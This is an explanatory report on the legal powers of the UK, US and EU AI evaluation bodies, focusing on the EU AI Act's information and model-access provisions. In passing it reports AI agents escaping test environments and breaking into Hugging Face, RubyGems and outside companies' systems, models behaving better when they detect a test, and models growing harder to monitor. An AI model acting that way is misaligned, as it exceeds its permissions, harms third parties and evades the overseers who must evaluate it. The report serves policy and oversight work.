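# Government AI evaluation bodies: what they can require from developers and what they cannot see

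## What government AI evaluation bodies are and on what legal footing they work

A government AI evaluation body tests AI models, either for dangerous capabilities or for compliance with the law. The three best known are the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom (UK AISI), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States (CAISI, which took a longer name in the autumn of 2026) and the AI Office of the European Commission. They deal with the same small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and often with the same models, but their legal powers differ widely. The AI Office can demand documents from a company, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses, whereas UK AISI can only request documents.

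### Models, weights, APIs and tests

An AI model is a program that a company has trained on large amounts of text and other data so that it can answer questions, write software or carry out a series of actions on a computer. The company that trains it is the developer (EU law uses the word "provider"). Training means adjusting an enormous number of values, called weights, until the program performs well, and these weights make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing to help with dangerous requests.

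Some developers publish their models' weights, while others keep them private and offer an API, an interface through which outsiders send requests to the model and receive its answers. An evaluator using an ordinary API sees only the requests and answers, which may pass through the developer's filters. The developer can also replace the model with a newer version or cut off access. Anyone who has downloaded published weights, including an evaluator, does not depend on the developer in these ways.

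A deployment path is a route by which a model comes into use. Examples are an API, published weights, the developer's own app, and another firm's product that includes the model. Developers also use their models internally, sometimes before the public has heard of them.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under chosen conditions. The evaluator picks an important ability, such as finding security holes in software, writes tasks that require it and have checkable results, gives the model suitable tools, and scores its attempts. In 2026, the AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of open-weight models (those with published weights) and closed ones. Two open-weight models from Chinese developers, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.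 A government can use this gap to estimate how long it has before an ability now behind a company's API is available to anyone with the hardware.

The figure does not show whether anyone has used either model to break into anything. A capability evaluation does not measure a model's realised outcome, which is what happens in the world because people use it.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test through better instructions, more attempts, better tools or a version without safeguards. If the evaluator does this badly, a dangerous model can look harmless. British officials knew of this problem from the start. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists among its research topics an "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate a system.

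### How the bodies arose

The British government launched the first of these bodies, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, at the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It built the institute on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. In the founding paper, the government gave two main reasons for creating it. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems were taking place inside the companies that made them, where no outsider, including governments, could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge, about weapons for example, that only a state holds. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

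The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's list of updates. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that an executive order of September 2026 directed all departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". After the order, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most of its agreements and published evaluations carry the older name, CAISI.

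The European AI Office, by contrast, had a law to enforce from the beginning. The Commission created it in 2024 to apply the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act puts extra safety duties on developers of the most capable general models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the AI Office's powers to enforce them from 2 August 2026 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In the year between, the office could engage with developers only informally.

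An international network, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, links these bodies to others. The AI Security Institute lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that, after talks in San Diego in December 2025, the members had renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and the UK had become its coordinator. The network met in Seoul in 2026.

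The network works on evaluation methods. Its San Diego meeting dealt with good practice in automated evaluations and produced what NIST (2026) called a preliminary consensus. Membership does not entitle a body to see any model. Members also still pursue national aims, and NIST added that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the network. Shared methods still have some practical value, because a regulator can make more use of another country's test result if it knows how the testers obtained it.

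### Researcher, evaluator and regulator

Government AI evaluation bodies can have three different roles. A researcher works out how to measure or reduce a risk and publishes the findings. An evaluator tests a particular model and reports the result to someone. A regulator decides whether a company has met its legal duties and can make it act if it has not. People often group these bodies together as "the AI safety institutes", and so expect one of them to do what only another can.

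UK AISI is a researcher and an evaluator. Its founding paper ruled out a regulator's role, stating that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. AISI's testing therefore does not amount to permission to release a model, and a company breaks no rule by releasing one against AISI's advice. Three years later, the AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, that it was still not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham, speaking about the dangers of AI on 30 November 2026, had "asked" companies to be transparent and was "offering" them the institute's expertise.

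CAISI is also an evaluator, not a regulator, and does research on measurement and voluntary standards. Its remit, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and includes assessing foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour. CAISI is also meant to serve as the industry's main point of contact in the US government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

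The AI Office is the only regulator of the three. It may also evaluate models, but only to enforce the Act, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Its weak point is staff. In May 2026, before its powers took effect, Christoph described the unit for systemic-risk models as small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. Europe is therefore divided between London, which has three years of testing experience, and Brussels, which has the legal power to compel developers.

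### Three legal footings

#### A statute that compels

A legislature can require developers by law to hand over information, give access to a model or change it, and can penalise them for refusing. The AI Act does all of this, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer cannot end the relationship by declining to cooperate. However, the evaluation body can use each power only for the purposes and under the conditions the law sets, and the developer can hold it to them.

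A statute also has to reach the developer. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. The EU gets around this by attaching duties to supplying a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. This works as long as the developer wants access to that market, but it works less well for published weights, which people can keep copying after the developer has left.

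#### An agreement that the developer may end

UK AISI and CAISI work mainly through voluntary agreements with developers, which settle which models the body will see, when, and in what form. The access can be very good. In May 2026 CAISI announced renegotiated agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, these provide for testing before release, in classified settings, on versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A willing developer can arrange that quickly, and its engineers can explain what the testers are looking at. A reluctant developer under legal order might be less helpful.

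The access lasts only as long as the developer, and anyone with influence over the developer, wants it to. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers. It wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. By 11 October the US government had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

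Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days without access and conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged position for granted. That seems right, though the speed of the reversal also matters. Britain had no legal remedy during those 17 days. The White House's request was enough even though it was not an order.

#### A power made for another purpose

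A government may also hold a power that its legislature created for another purpose and apply it to AI models. The clearest example is export control, which is meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that suspended access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers, as Xinhua reported in *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

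So a rule about foreigners also cut off Americans' access to two models for more than two weeks. The case shows how strong export control can be and how poorly suited it may be to this use. Export control restricts who can receive a technology. It was not designed to set a safety standard that developers could work towards, or to help officials find out what a model can do.

This also makes it harder to tell what "voluntary" means in the American case. CAISI, which signs agreements with developers, is part of the Commerce Department, which lifted the export restriction. Developers presumably consider this when deciding whether to cooperate with CAISI, although it is hard to judge from outside how much it influences them. The terms are not all public either. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models in August 2026 but had still not released it the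 following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The questions an evaluator has to answer

Whatever the footing, an evaluator faces five questions, and the order matters because each answer limits the next.

One question is what information an evaluator may ask a developer for, including the developer's own test results, its account of the training, and its reports of things that went wrong. This comes before any testing, because an evaluator who does not know that a model exists, or that the company is using a stronger version internally, cannot ask to see it.

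An evaluation body's access to a model can range from the public API, where officials get about the same access as paying customers, to versions without safeguards, to the model's weights. The kind of access determines which tests officials can run and how far they can go in eliciting the model's capabilities.

*What may I order?* A body may be able to require a fix, restrict a model or take it off the market, or it may have none of these powers. A body without them needs to know before the test begins who could act on a bad result and how the result will reach them. British arrangements have gaps on all three questions so far. The Commons committee found that they do not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model differ.

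Even an evaluator with the weights and every document has only tested a model under chosen conditions at one moment. The effects of the model's use appear later, wherever it is deployed, and much of the evidence about them is held by other firms, users and people harmed by that use. A power over the developer does not extend to most of these firms and people.

Legal status settles only part of whether an evaluation body can be trusted. A body can be legally independent while its staff, budget, tests and access all come from the companies it examines or from a minister with a stake in the result. Independence of provenance means independence judged by where these things come from. In October 2026, for example, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of models, through a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes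 first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The tests may well be good, but someone relying on a result from them would still want to know who wrote the questions, who paid for them, and which developers are Scale's customers.

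## Requiring information from a developer under EU law

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose AI model. In August 2026, this became the first of the Commission's new powers to come into use. The stronger powers to test models and order fixes partly depend on it, since officials who know little about a model cannot choose a sensible test or fix.

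### What Article 91 allows

Only the Commission can send an Article 91 request, and it acts through the AI Office. A national regulator that wants a request sent has to ask the Commission. The current text is in the European Commission's *Article 91*.

The Commission may ask for the documentation a developer must already have drawn up under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. It may also ask for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer complies. This second category is much wider and could include internal test results or answers that an engineer has to write from scratch. But the information must be relevant to compliance with the Act, so a developer can contest a question unrelated to its duties.

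Before sending a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, the Act's term for formal talks with the developer. The developer cannot insist on one. The dialogue can help officials learn which records the company keeps, and what it calls them, before they word the request. The Commission also holds less formal talks. Its guidance page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with the formal powers kept for cases where talks are not enough.

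The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 does not fix the length of the deadline. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, a developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation.

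Under the same regulation, the Commission can request information before it opens formal proceedings, so a request does not amount to an accusation. Each request or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission may fine the conduct it is investigating, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The regulation also provides for developers to share information in real time through an API, and the Commission decides the method and duration. Officials could in principle use this to follow a changing figure instead of waiting for a written reply.

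The developer or its representative must supply the information. Its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the developer stays fully responsible for anything wrong or missing.

A request can also start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who support the AI Office. The panel must go through the Commission, which has the power to request information from developers under Article 91. If the panel submits a substantiated request, the Commission may ask the developer for information that the panel needs for its tasks, provided the demand is proportionate, but it can also refuse. This lets outside experts raise technical questions that officials might not have thought of.

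### The documents a developer must already have

Article 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models of every size. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used in training. An annex to the Act lists what the technical documentation must cover, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the design of the training process, the origin of the data, the computing power used and the energy consumed. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

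An official can read the training summary without using Article 91 because it is public. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the developer must post it on its website, and wherever else it publicly distributes the model, by the time the model goes on the EU market. The Commission's template for the summary sets only a minimum level of detail.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The documentation requirements are clearer for some of these duties than for others. Article 55 requires the developer to document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and serious incidents, and the annex also requires a description of evaluation methods and results. Neither specifies how to record,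 for instance, a decision to release a model despite a worrying test result.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills much of this gap. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety and security chapter writes a framework describing how it will assess and manage systemic risks. For each model, it then writes a report on the risks it found, the tests it ran and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It normally sends this report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market.

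When a developer has signed, an official can start from a named document and ask where the company's practice departed from it. Developers that have not signed have the same legal duties but must show that they meet them in some other way, so the official first has to ask what documents exist. Non-signatories should also expect more questions, because the AI Office knows less about them at the start. According to the Commission's guidance, most of the relevant developers have signed.

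The Code's documents have a weakness as evidence because the developer writes its own framework, including the levels of risk at which it will act. An official who obtains the framework can check whether the developer followed its own rules. It is harder to judge whether those rules were strict enough, and the framework does not help much with that.

What the Commission can enforce also depends on when a model reached the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the duties for models released from August 2025 on, but developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. The firm advises developers to determine which of their models the rules already cover and to document their reasoning. An official would do well to ask for that analysis early, because companies often update a model under the same name.

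In March 2026, before enforcement began, an AI Office official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the training summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents developers of general-purpose models, and so has both a close view of the process and a stake in it.

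A Commission spokesman told MLex, a regulatory news service, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission has not named them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she added that some developers had not received the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

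The Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had picked out developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered earlier informal questions on copyright. The Commission sent developers of models with systemic risk additional questions on their Article 55 duties: how they protect a model against theft by people or by an AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

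It is less clear when OpenAI and Anthropic received requests. Both had reported serious incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions on its own, had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September the Commission would still not say whether either company had received a formal request. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the requests had gone mainly to firms not yet in informal contact with the AI Office (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

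Both companies had received a formal request by mid-October, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). This sequence matched the Commission's guidance, which said that talks would come first and formal powers would follow if the talks fell short. The requests also suggest that a close informal relationship with the AI Office delays a formal request but does not rule one out.

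None of the replies is public. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. Perhaps the earlier answers left gaps, or perhaps the Commission was responding to the several further incidents that had come to light since August.

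### Whether "simple" means voluntary

"Simple request" is an established term in EU competition law, and lawyers reading the August letters would have recognised it. The law firm Orrick (2024) had already suggested that developers look to competition cases to learn how the Commission might use its powers under the AI Act.

In competition investigations, the Commission can seek information through a simple request or a formal decision. A company may decline to answer a simple request without penalty, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission requests the information by formal decision, the company must answer, and the Commission can fine it if it does not.

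The AI Act does not make this distinction. Article 91 provides for one kind of request, which the developer "shall" answer, and the implementing regulation has no separate category of simple requests. The word "simple" in the title therefore does not have its competition-law meaning. A developer that treated the letter as optional would be taking a serious risk, because failure to comply may itself lead to enforcement action and fines, according to Wilson Sonsini.

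The Commission may still be following competition practice out of habit. Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a second one, after which the company faces a fine for not responding. This resembles the two steps of a competition case. But Article 91 does not require a second request, and a developer would be unwise to count on getting one.

### Sources other than the developer

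Besides asking the developer, the AI Office can learn about a model from people who use it, build on it or work on it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced three channels for this in the summer of 2026.

Any person or organisation can use the complaint tool, but it covers AI systems supervised by the AI Office, meaning finished products such as a chatbot from the company that also made the underlying model. The tool has no obvious place for a member of the public to complain about a developer they suspect of skipping its risk assessment.

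Firms that build their own products on another company's model can use the downstream channel, under Article 89, to complain that the developer has breached its duties. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* lists technical documentation, copyright policies, incident reporting and cybersecurity among the possible subjects. These firms may notice problems early, because they receive the developer's documentation and see how the model behaves with real customers. But they also depend on the developer for their product, which gives them a reason not to complain. If a firm's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the firm's views before closing them.

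The whistleblower tool is for people who work with developers. According to PPC Land, the Commission promises to treat reports through all three channels confidentially, but two channels require complainants to give their names, and the AI Office keeps case files for ten years after a case closes.

A report from inside a company is especially useful in combination with Article 91. An employee may know a document's title and author but be unable to hand it over safely. The AI Office can then require the developer to produce it. Even if the AI Office keeps the employee's identity confidential, the employer may guess who spoke. Many employees of the leading developers also work in the United States, where EU whistleblower protections are of little practical help.

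Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and the relevant facts. The Commission can then use its powers over the developer, including the power to request information. The panel does not depend on insiders, since its members can study published models and research without anyone's permission, but they have no special access to information about what happens inside a company.

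### How a request fails

A developer can answer a request honestly and in full and still leave the AI Office unaware of something important. The most basic reason is that nobody at the company recorded it. Article 91 can oblige a developer to write an explanation, but the developer cannot produce a log of what an agent did during a test if it never kept one. The Commission's November question about the number of incidents has the same problem, because a company can only count the incidents it noticed, and it may notice fewer if its newest models are harder to monitor.

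Officials also have to know what to ask. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In May 2026 OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. Outside researchers made this public only on 11 September, more than two weeks after the first requests went out. Unless the Commission had heard about the attack privately, it could not have asked about it by name in those requests.

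Open questions help with this. An official can ask for every incident above a stated severity, a list of models in internal use, or an index of the evaluations run on a model, and then request particular documents from it. The November questions were more open in this way. But open questions are easier to answer vaguely, and Article 91 requires the Commission to specify the information it wants. It is probably best to ask for a list and define precisely what must go on it. The official should also ask which records the company does not keep, to learn where a different method is needed.

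The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers quoted in coverage of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases argue that the AI Office therefore cannot investigate incidents during testing. If they are right, a developer could refuse questions about such incidents, because the answers would not be necessary for assessing compliance. The Commission could reasonably reply that a company selling models with systemic risk must assess and reduce their risks, and that an escape during testing is relevant to whether it does so competently. This argument fits the November questions about changes to risk assessment and security well, but it is weaker for a model that the company has never released and does not intend to release.

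Developers may also give false or selective answers. The threat of a fine for misleading information only works if the AI Office can detect that the information is misleading. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) argue that the most demanding duties in the Act rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing power and evaluation results.

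The Commission reserves the right to interview company employees during investigations, but checking developers' answers takes staff as well as legal powers. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 staff to the AI Office at the end of July. An earlier study by Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With more than 30 companies to question, the AI Office will have to choose which answers to examine closely. Examining a claim about what a model can do closely requires testing the model.

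## Obtaining access to the model and evaluating it under EU law

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test a general-purpose AI model, or have outside experts test it, and lets the Commission order the developer to give them access. As of early December 2026, four months after the power took effect, the Commission does not appear to have used it. But an evaluation could be under way without the public knowing, because neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to announce one.

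### Two grounds for an evaluation

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model, and either is enough. The first allows the Office to test a general-purpose model of any size to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Officials must be able to explain what the developer's answers left open. For example, documents alone can hardly prove a claim that a model cannot plan a cyberattack without human help.

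The condition refers to information gathered under Article 91. An official who has relied on informal talks may therefore have to send a formal request first, even if the developer's voluntary documents were clearly inadequate.

The AI Office may also test a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level. This ground covers only models in the systemic-risk category, but it does not require an earlier information request or any suspicion of a breach. The Act mentions a qualified alert from the scientific panel as a trigger, but introduces it with the words "in particular", so officials can also act on an incident report or a press report. That makes this the quicker ground after an incident, although in an emergency the Commission can order interim measures without waiting for a test.

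### From the Board to the order for access

Before it evaluates a model, the AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has a representative from each member state. The Act does not require the Board's consent, so the AI Office can go ahead even if the Board has doubts.

Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer, as it may before an information request. Under Article 92, the dialogue covers the developer's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risks, and its other procedures for reducing them. Officials might learn, for instance, that the company no longer runs the version of the model they meant to test, but the dialogue also gives the developer warning of a possible evaluation.

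The request for access must contain the same formal details as an information request and must also give reasons. The European Commission's implementing regulation adds that the decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (the amount of work it gets through in a given time). These details are important because a test of an AI agent can need thousands of hours of model time. A developer could stretch a two-week test into months by providing a very slow connection, without refusing access.

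Neither text specifies how long the deadline is. The developer must provide access "without undue delay" and can ask for more time on the same terms as for an information request.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover, the Act's usual ceiling. Christoph gave a lower maximum, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, but that appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 sets a single ceiling and Wilson Sonsini (2026) mentions no lower one.

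### What each kind of access reveals

Article 2 of the implementing regulation lists the kinds of access the Commission may demand. The table shows what an evaluator can learn from each.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| API | How the model answers customers, with the developer's filters in place | Whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter, and whether the model could do the task if it tried |
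| Internal access | What versions without safeguards can do, and how models behave that only staff can use | How the developer's software filters requests and calculates test scores |
| Source code | Whether a safeguard described in the documents exists, and how the developer counted failed attempts | What the model learned in training, which is stored in the weights |
| Weights | How the model behaves after further training, and so what a thief could do with it | Which tools, permissions and protections surround the model in practice |
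| Hosting infrastructure | Which version customers receive, what an agent can reach on the network, and who can copy the weights | What happens inside the model while it works |
| System state during use | Which internal signals accompany an answer, and whether changing them changes the answer | Why the developer considered the model safe enough |

An official can ask for any of these kinds of access without asking for those above it in the table. Someone who holds the weights can already study the model's internal signals on their own machines. Access to the system state allows similar study on the developer's machines, with the model's real tools and memory attached and without copying the weights. This will often be the better choice, because a copy of a leading model's weights would make the AI Office a target for thieves, and running the model would require expensive hardware.

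Access to the system state can also help evaluators assess models that behave better when they recognise a test. Evaluators can look for the internal signals that accompany this recognition, suppress them, and run the same task again, a technique called activation steering. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) mentions researchers who tried it on a model they had trained to notice when it was being evaluated.

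Under the regulation, access may include everything that the developer's employees have, but "is not limited to" this. A developer therefore cannot refuse access to a tool on the ground that only a few senior engineers have it. Access must still be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so an official who asked for all six kinds of access every time would risk a legal challenge.

The last cell of the table concerns human decisions. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access alone does not reveal how a developer decided what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation, or when to stop testing, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers disclose these choices without telling them how to choose. The AI Office can already ask for an explanation under Article 91, but common categories would make companies' answers easier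 to compare.

Evaluators could also learn about such decisions by spending time inside the company. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in the leading developers' offices. The AI Office is looking into "embedded evaluation", in which independent outsiders get employee-like access to models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office will hold a workshop in January 2027 on questions including whether the evaluators should see training data, logs of internal use and incident records, how long they should stay, and who should settle disputes about the scope of their work. The Commission has the legal power to demand very deep access but is still asking experts how to organise it.

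### Constraints and logging

The developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. Technical constraints include limits on the number of requests, filters that block dangerous questions, and software that suspends suspicious accounts. Contract terms can also impede an evaluation, for example by forbidding users to ask the model about weapons. Because the rule covers only material obstacles, the developer could probably still insist on identity checks, or on a secure room for the most sensitive work, as long as the testers can do their job.

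The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's use of the model, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that records the testers' requests learns the test questions. It could then train the model on them, or prepare a defence before the AI Office has finished the evaluation.

Switching off all logging would be unwise because developers use logs to notice intruders and to detect an agent that has left its test environment, which is a real danger in a test of hacking skills. An official can instead order the developer to stop recording the content of the requests but keep its security alarms on. The testers should keep their own full records because they may later have to prove what the model did. They may also need some access to the hosting infrastructure, since it is difficult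 to confirm from outside that the developer has stopped recording the content.

### Who carries out the tests

The AI Office can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. Article 4 of the implementing regulation provides three ways to appoint them. The Commission can publish a call for expressions of interest, with selection criteria, and choose from the people who respond. It can appoint members of the scientific panel without a call. It can also hire experts under the EU's general procurement rules, which probably suit a testing company better than an individual.

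A call also lets the Commission set up a standing list of experts, from which it can later appoint people without another selection procedure. If officials publish their first call only after an incident, they may wait weeks for applications while customers continue to use the model.

Experts must be independent of developers, keep what they see confidential, and maintain adequate security. The developer can object to the choice of expert, giving reasons, but cannot veto it.

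### A request from first doubt to test result

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a model with systemic risk through an API and claims in its safety report that the model cannot break into a company's network without human help. A firm that builds on the model then complains to the AI Office that an agent got into servers it had no permission to use.

The official in charge could go straight to an evaluation on the systemic-risk ground, but a single complaint is weak support for that and may have a simple explanation. The official therefore first sends an Article 91 request for the records of the developer's network tests. The records show that the developer stopped every attempt after an hour, so the model may have failed only because it ran out of time. No document can settle whether it would have succeeded with more time, which allows the official to use the compliance ground. The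 official also relies on the systemic-risk ground, in case the developer challenges the compliance ground in court.

A structured dialogue would normally give the developer some warning of what the AI Office is interested in, but the developer already knows this from the information request. The officials hold one meeting with the company and learn that it keeps a version of the model that does not refuse hacking tasks. The AI Office then consults the Board.

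The released model refuses most hacking tasks, so testing it only through the public API would mainly measure its safeguards. The official asks for both the released model and a version without safeguards, because comparing them will show how much the safeguards prevent. Having the weights would also let testers retrain the model, but they do not need to do that to answer this question, and the AI Office would have to keep its copy secure.

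The AI Office's own specialists are busy with the replies to its information requests, so the official appoints two network security experts from the standing list and asks a member of the scientific panel to check their plan. The plan has 20 tasks, each attempted ten times on each of the two versions. Each attempt can last up to a day, so the test could take up to 9,600 hours of model time. The Commission's decision therefore requires enough capacity to run 30 agents at once for two weeks. It also names the exact versions, forbids the developer to change them during the test, restricts logging, and sets a deadline of ten working days. The developer asks for a month, but the Commission grants five more days because the model is still on sale.

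The experts build an imitation company network with no connection to the internet. The version without refusals completes nine of the 20 tasks and the released version completes two, whereas the developer had reported none. The experts reproduce the two successes and confirm that the model did not exploit a mistake in their network. The AI Office now has evidence that the safety report was wrong about a model on sale, although it does not know whether any customer has used the model in this way.

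### Models that the developer has not released

The model in the invented case was already on the market, so the case avoids the most disputed question about Article 92. Some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 involved models that were not on the market. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

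When the powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act is less clear than that. These are the main provisions:

- Article 2(1) applies the Act to developers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Under Article 3, this means supplying a model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.
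- Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or, in the case of an AI system, before someone puts it into service.
- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model.
- Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company has developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
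- Recital 97 deals with a developer that builds its own model into its own AI system. Once the developer puts the system into service, the model counts as being on the market. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

A recital helps courts to interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

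#### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, Article 92 does not apply to a model until the developer supplies it to someone in the EU, because the article covers only general-purpose AI models and a model still in testing falls outside that definition. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Scannell thinks lawmakers never envisaged agents that escape during testing.

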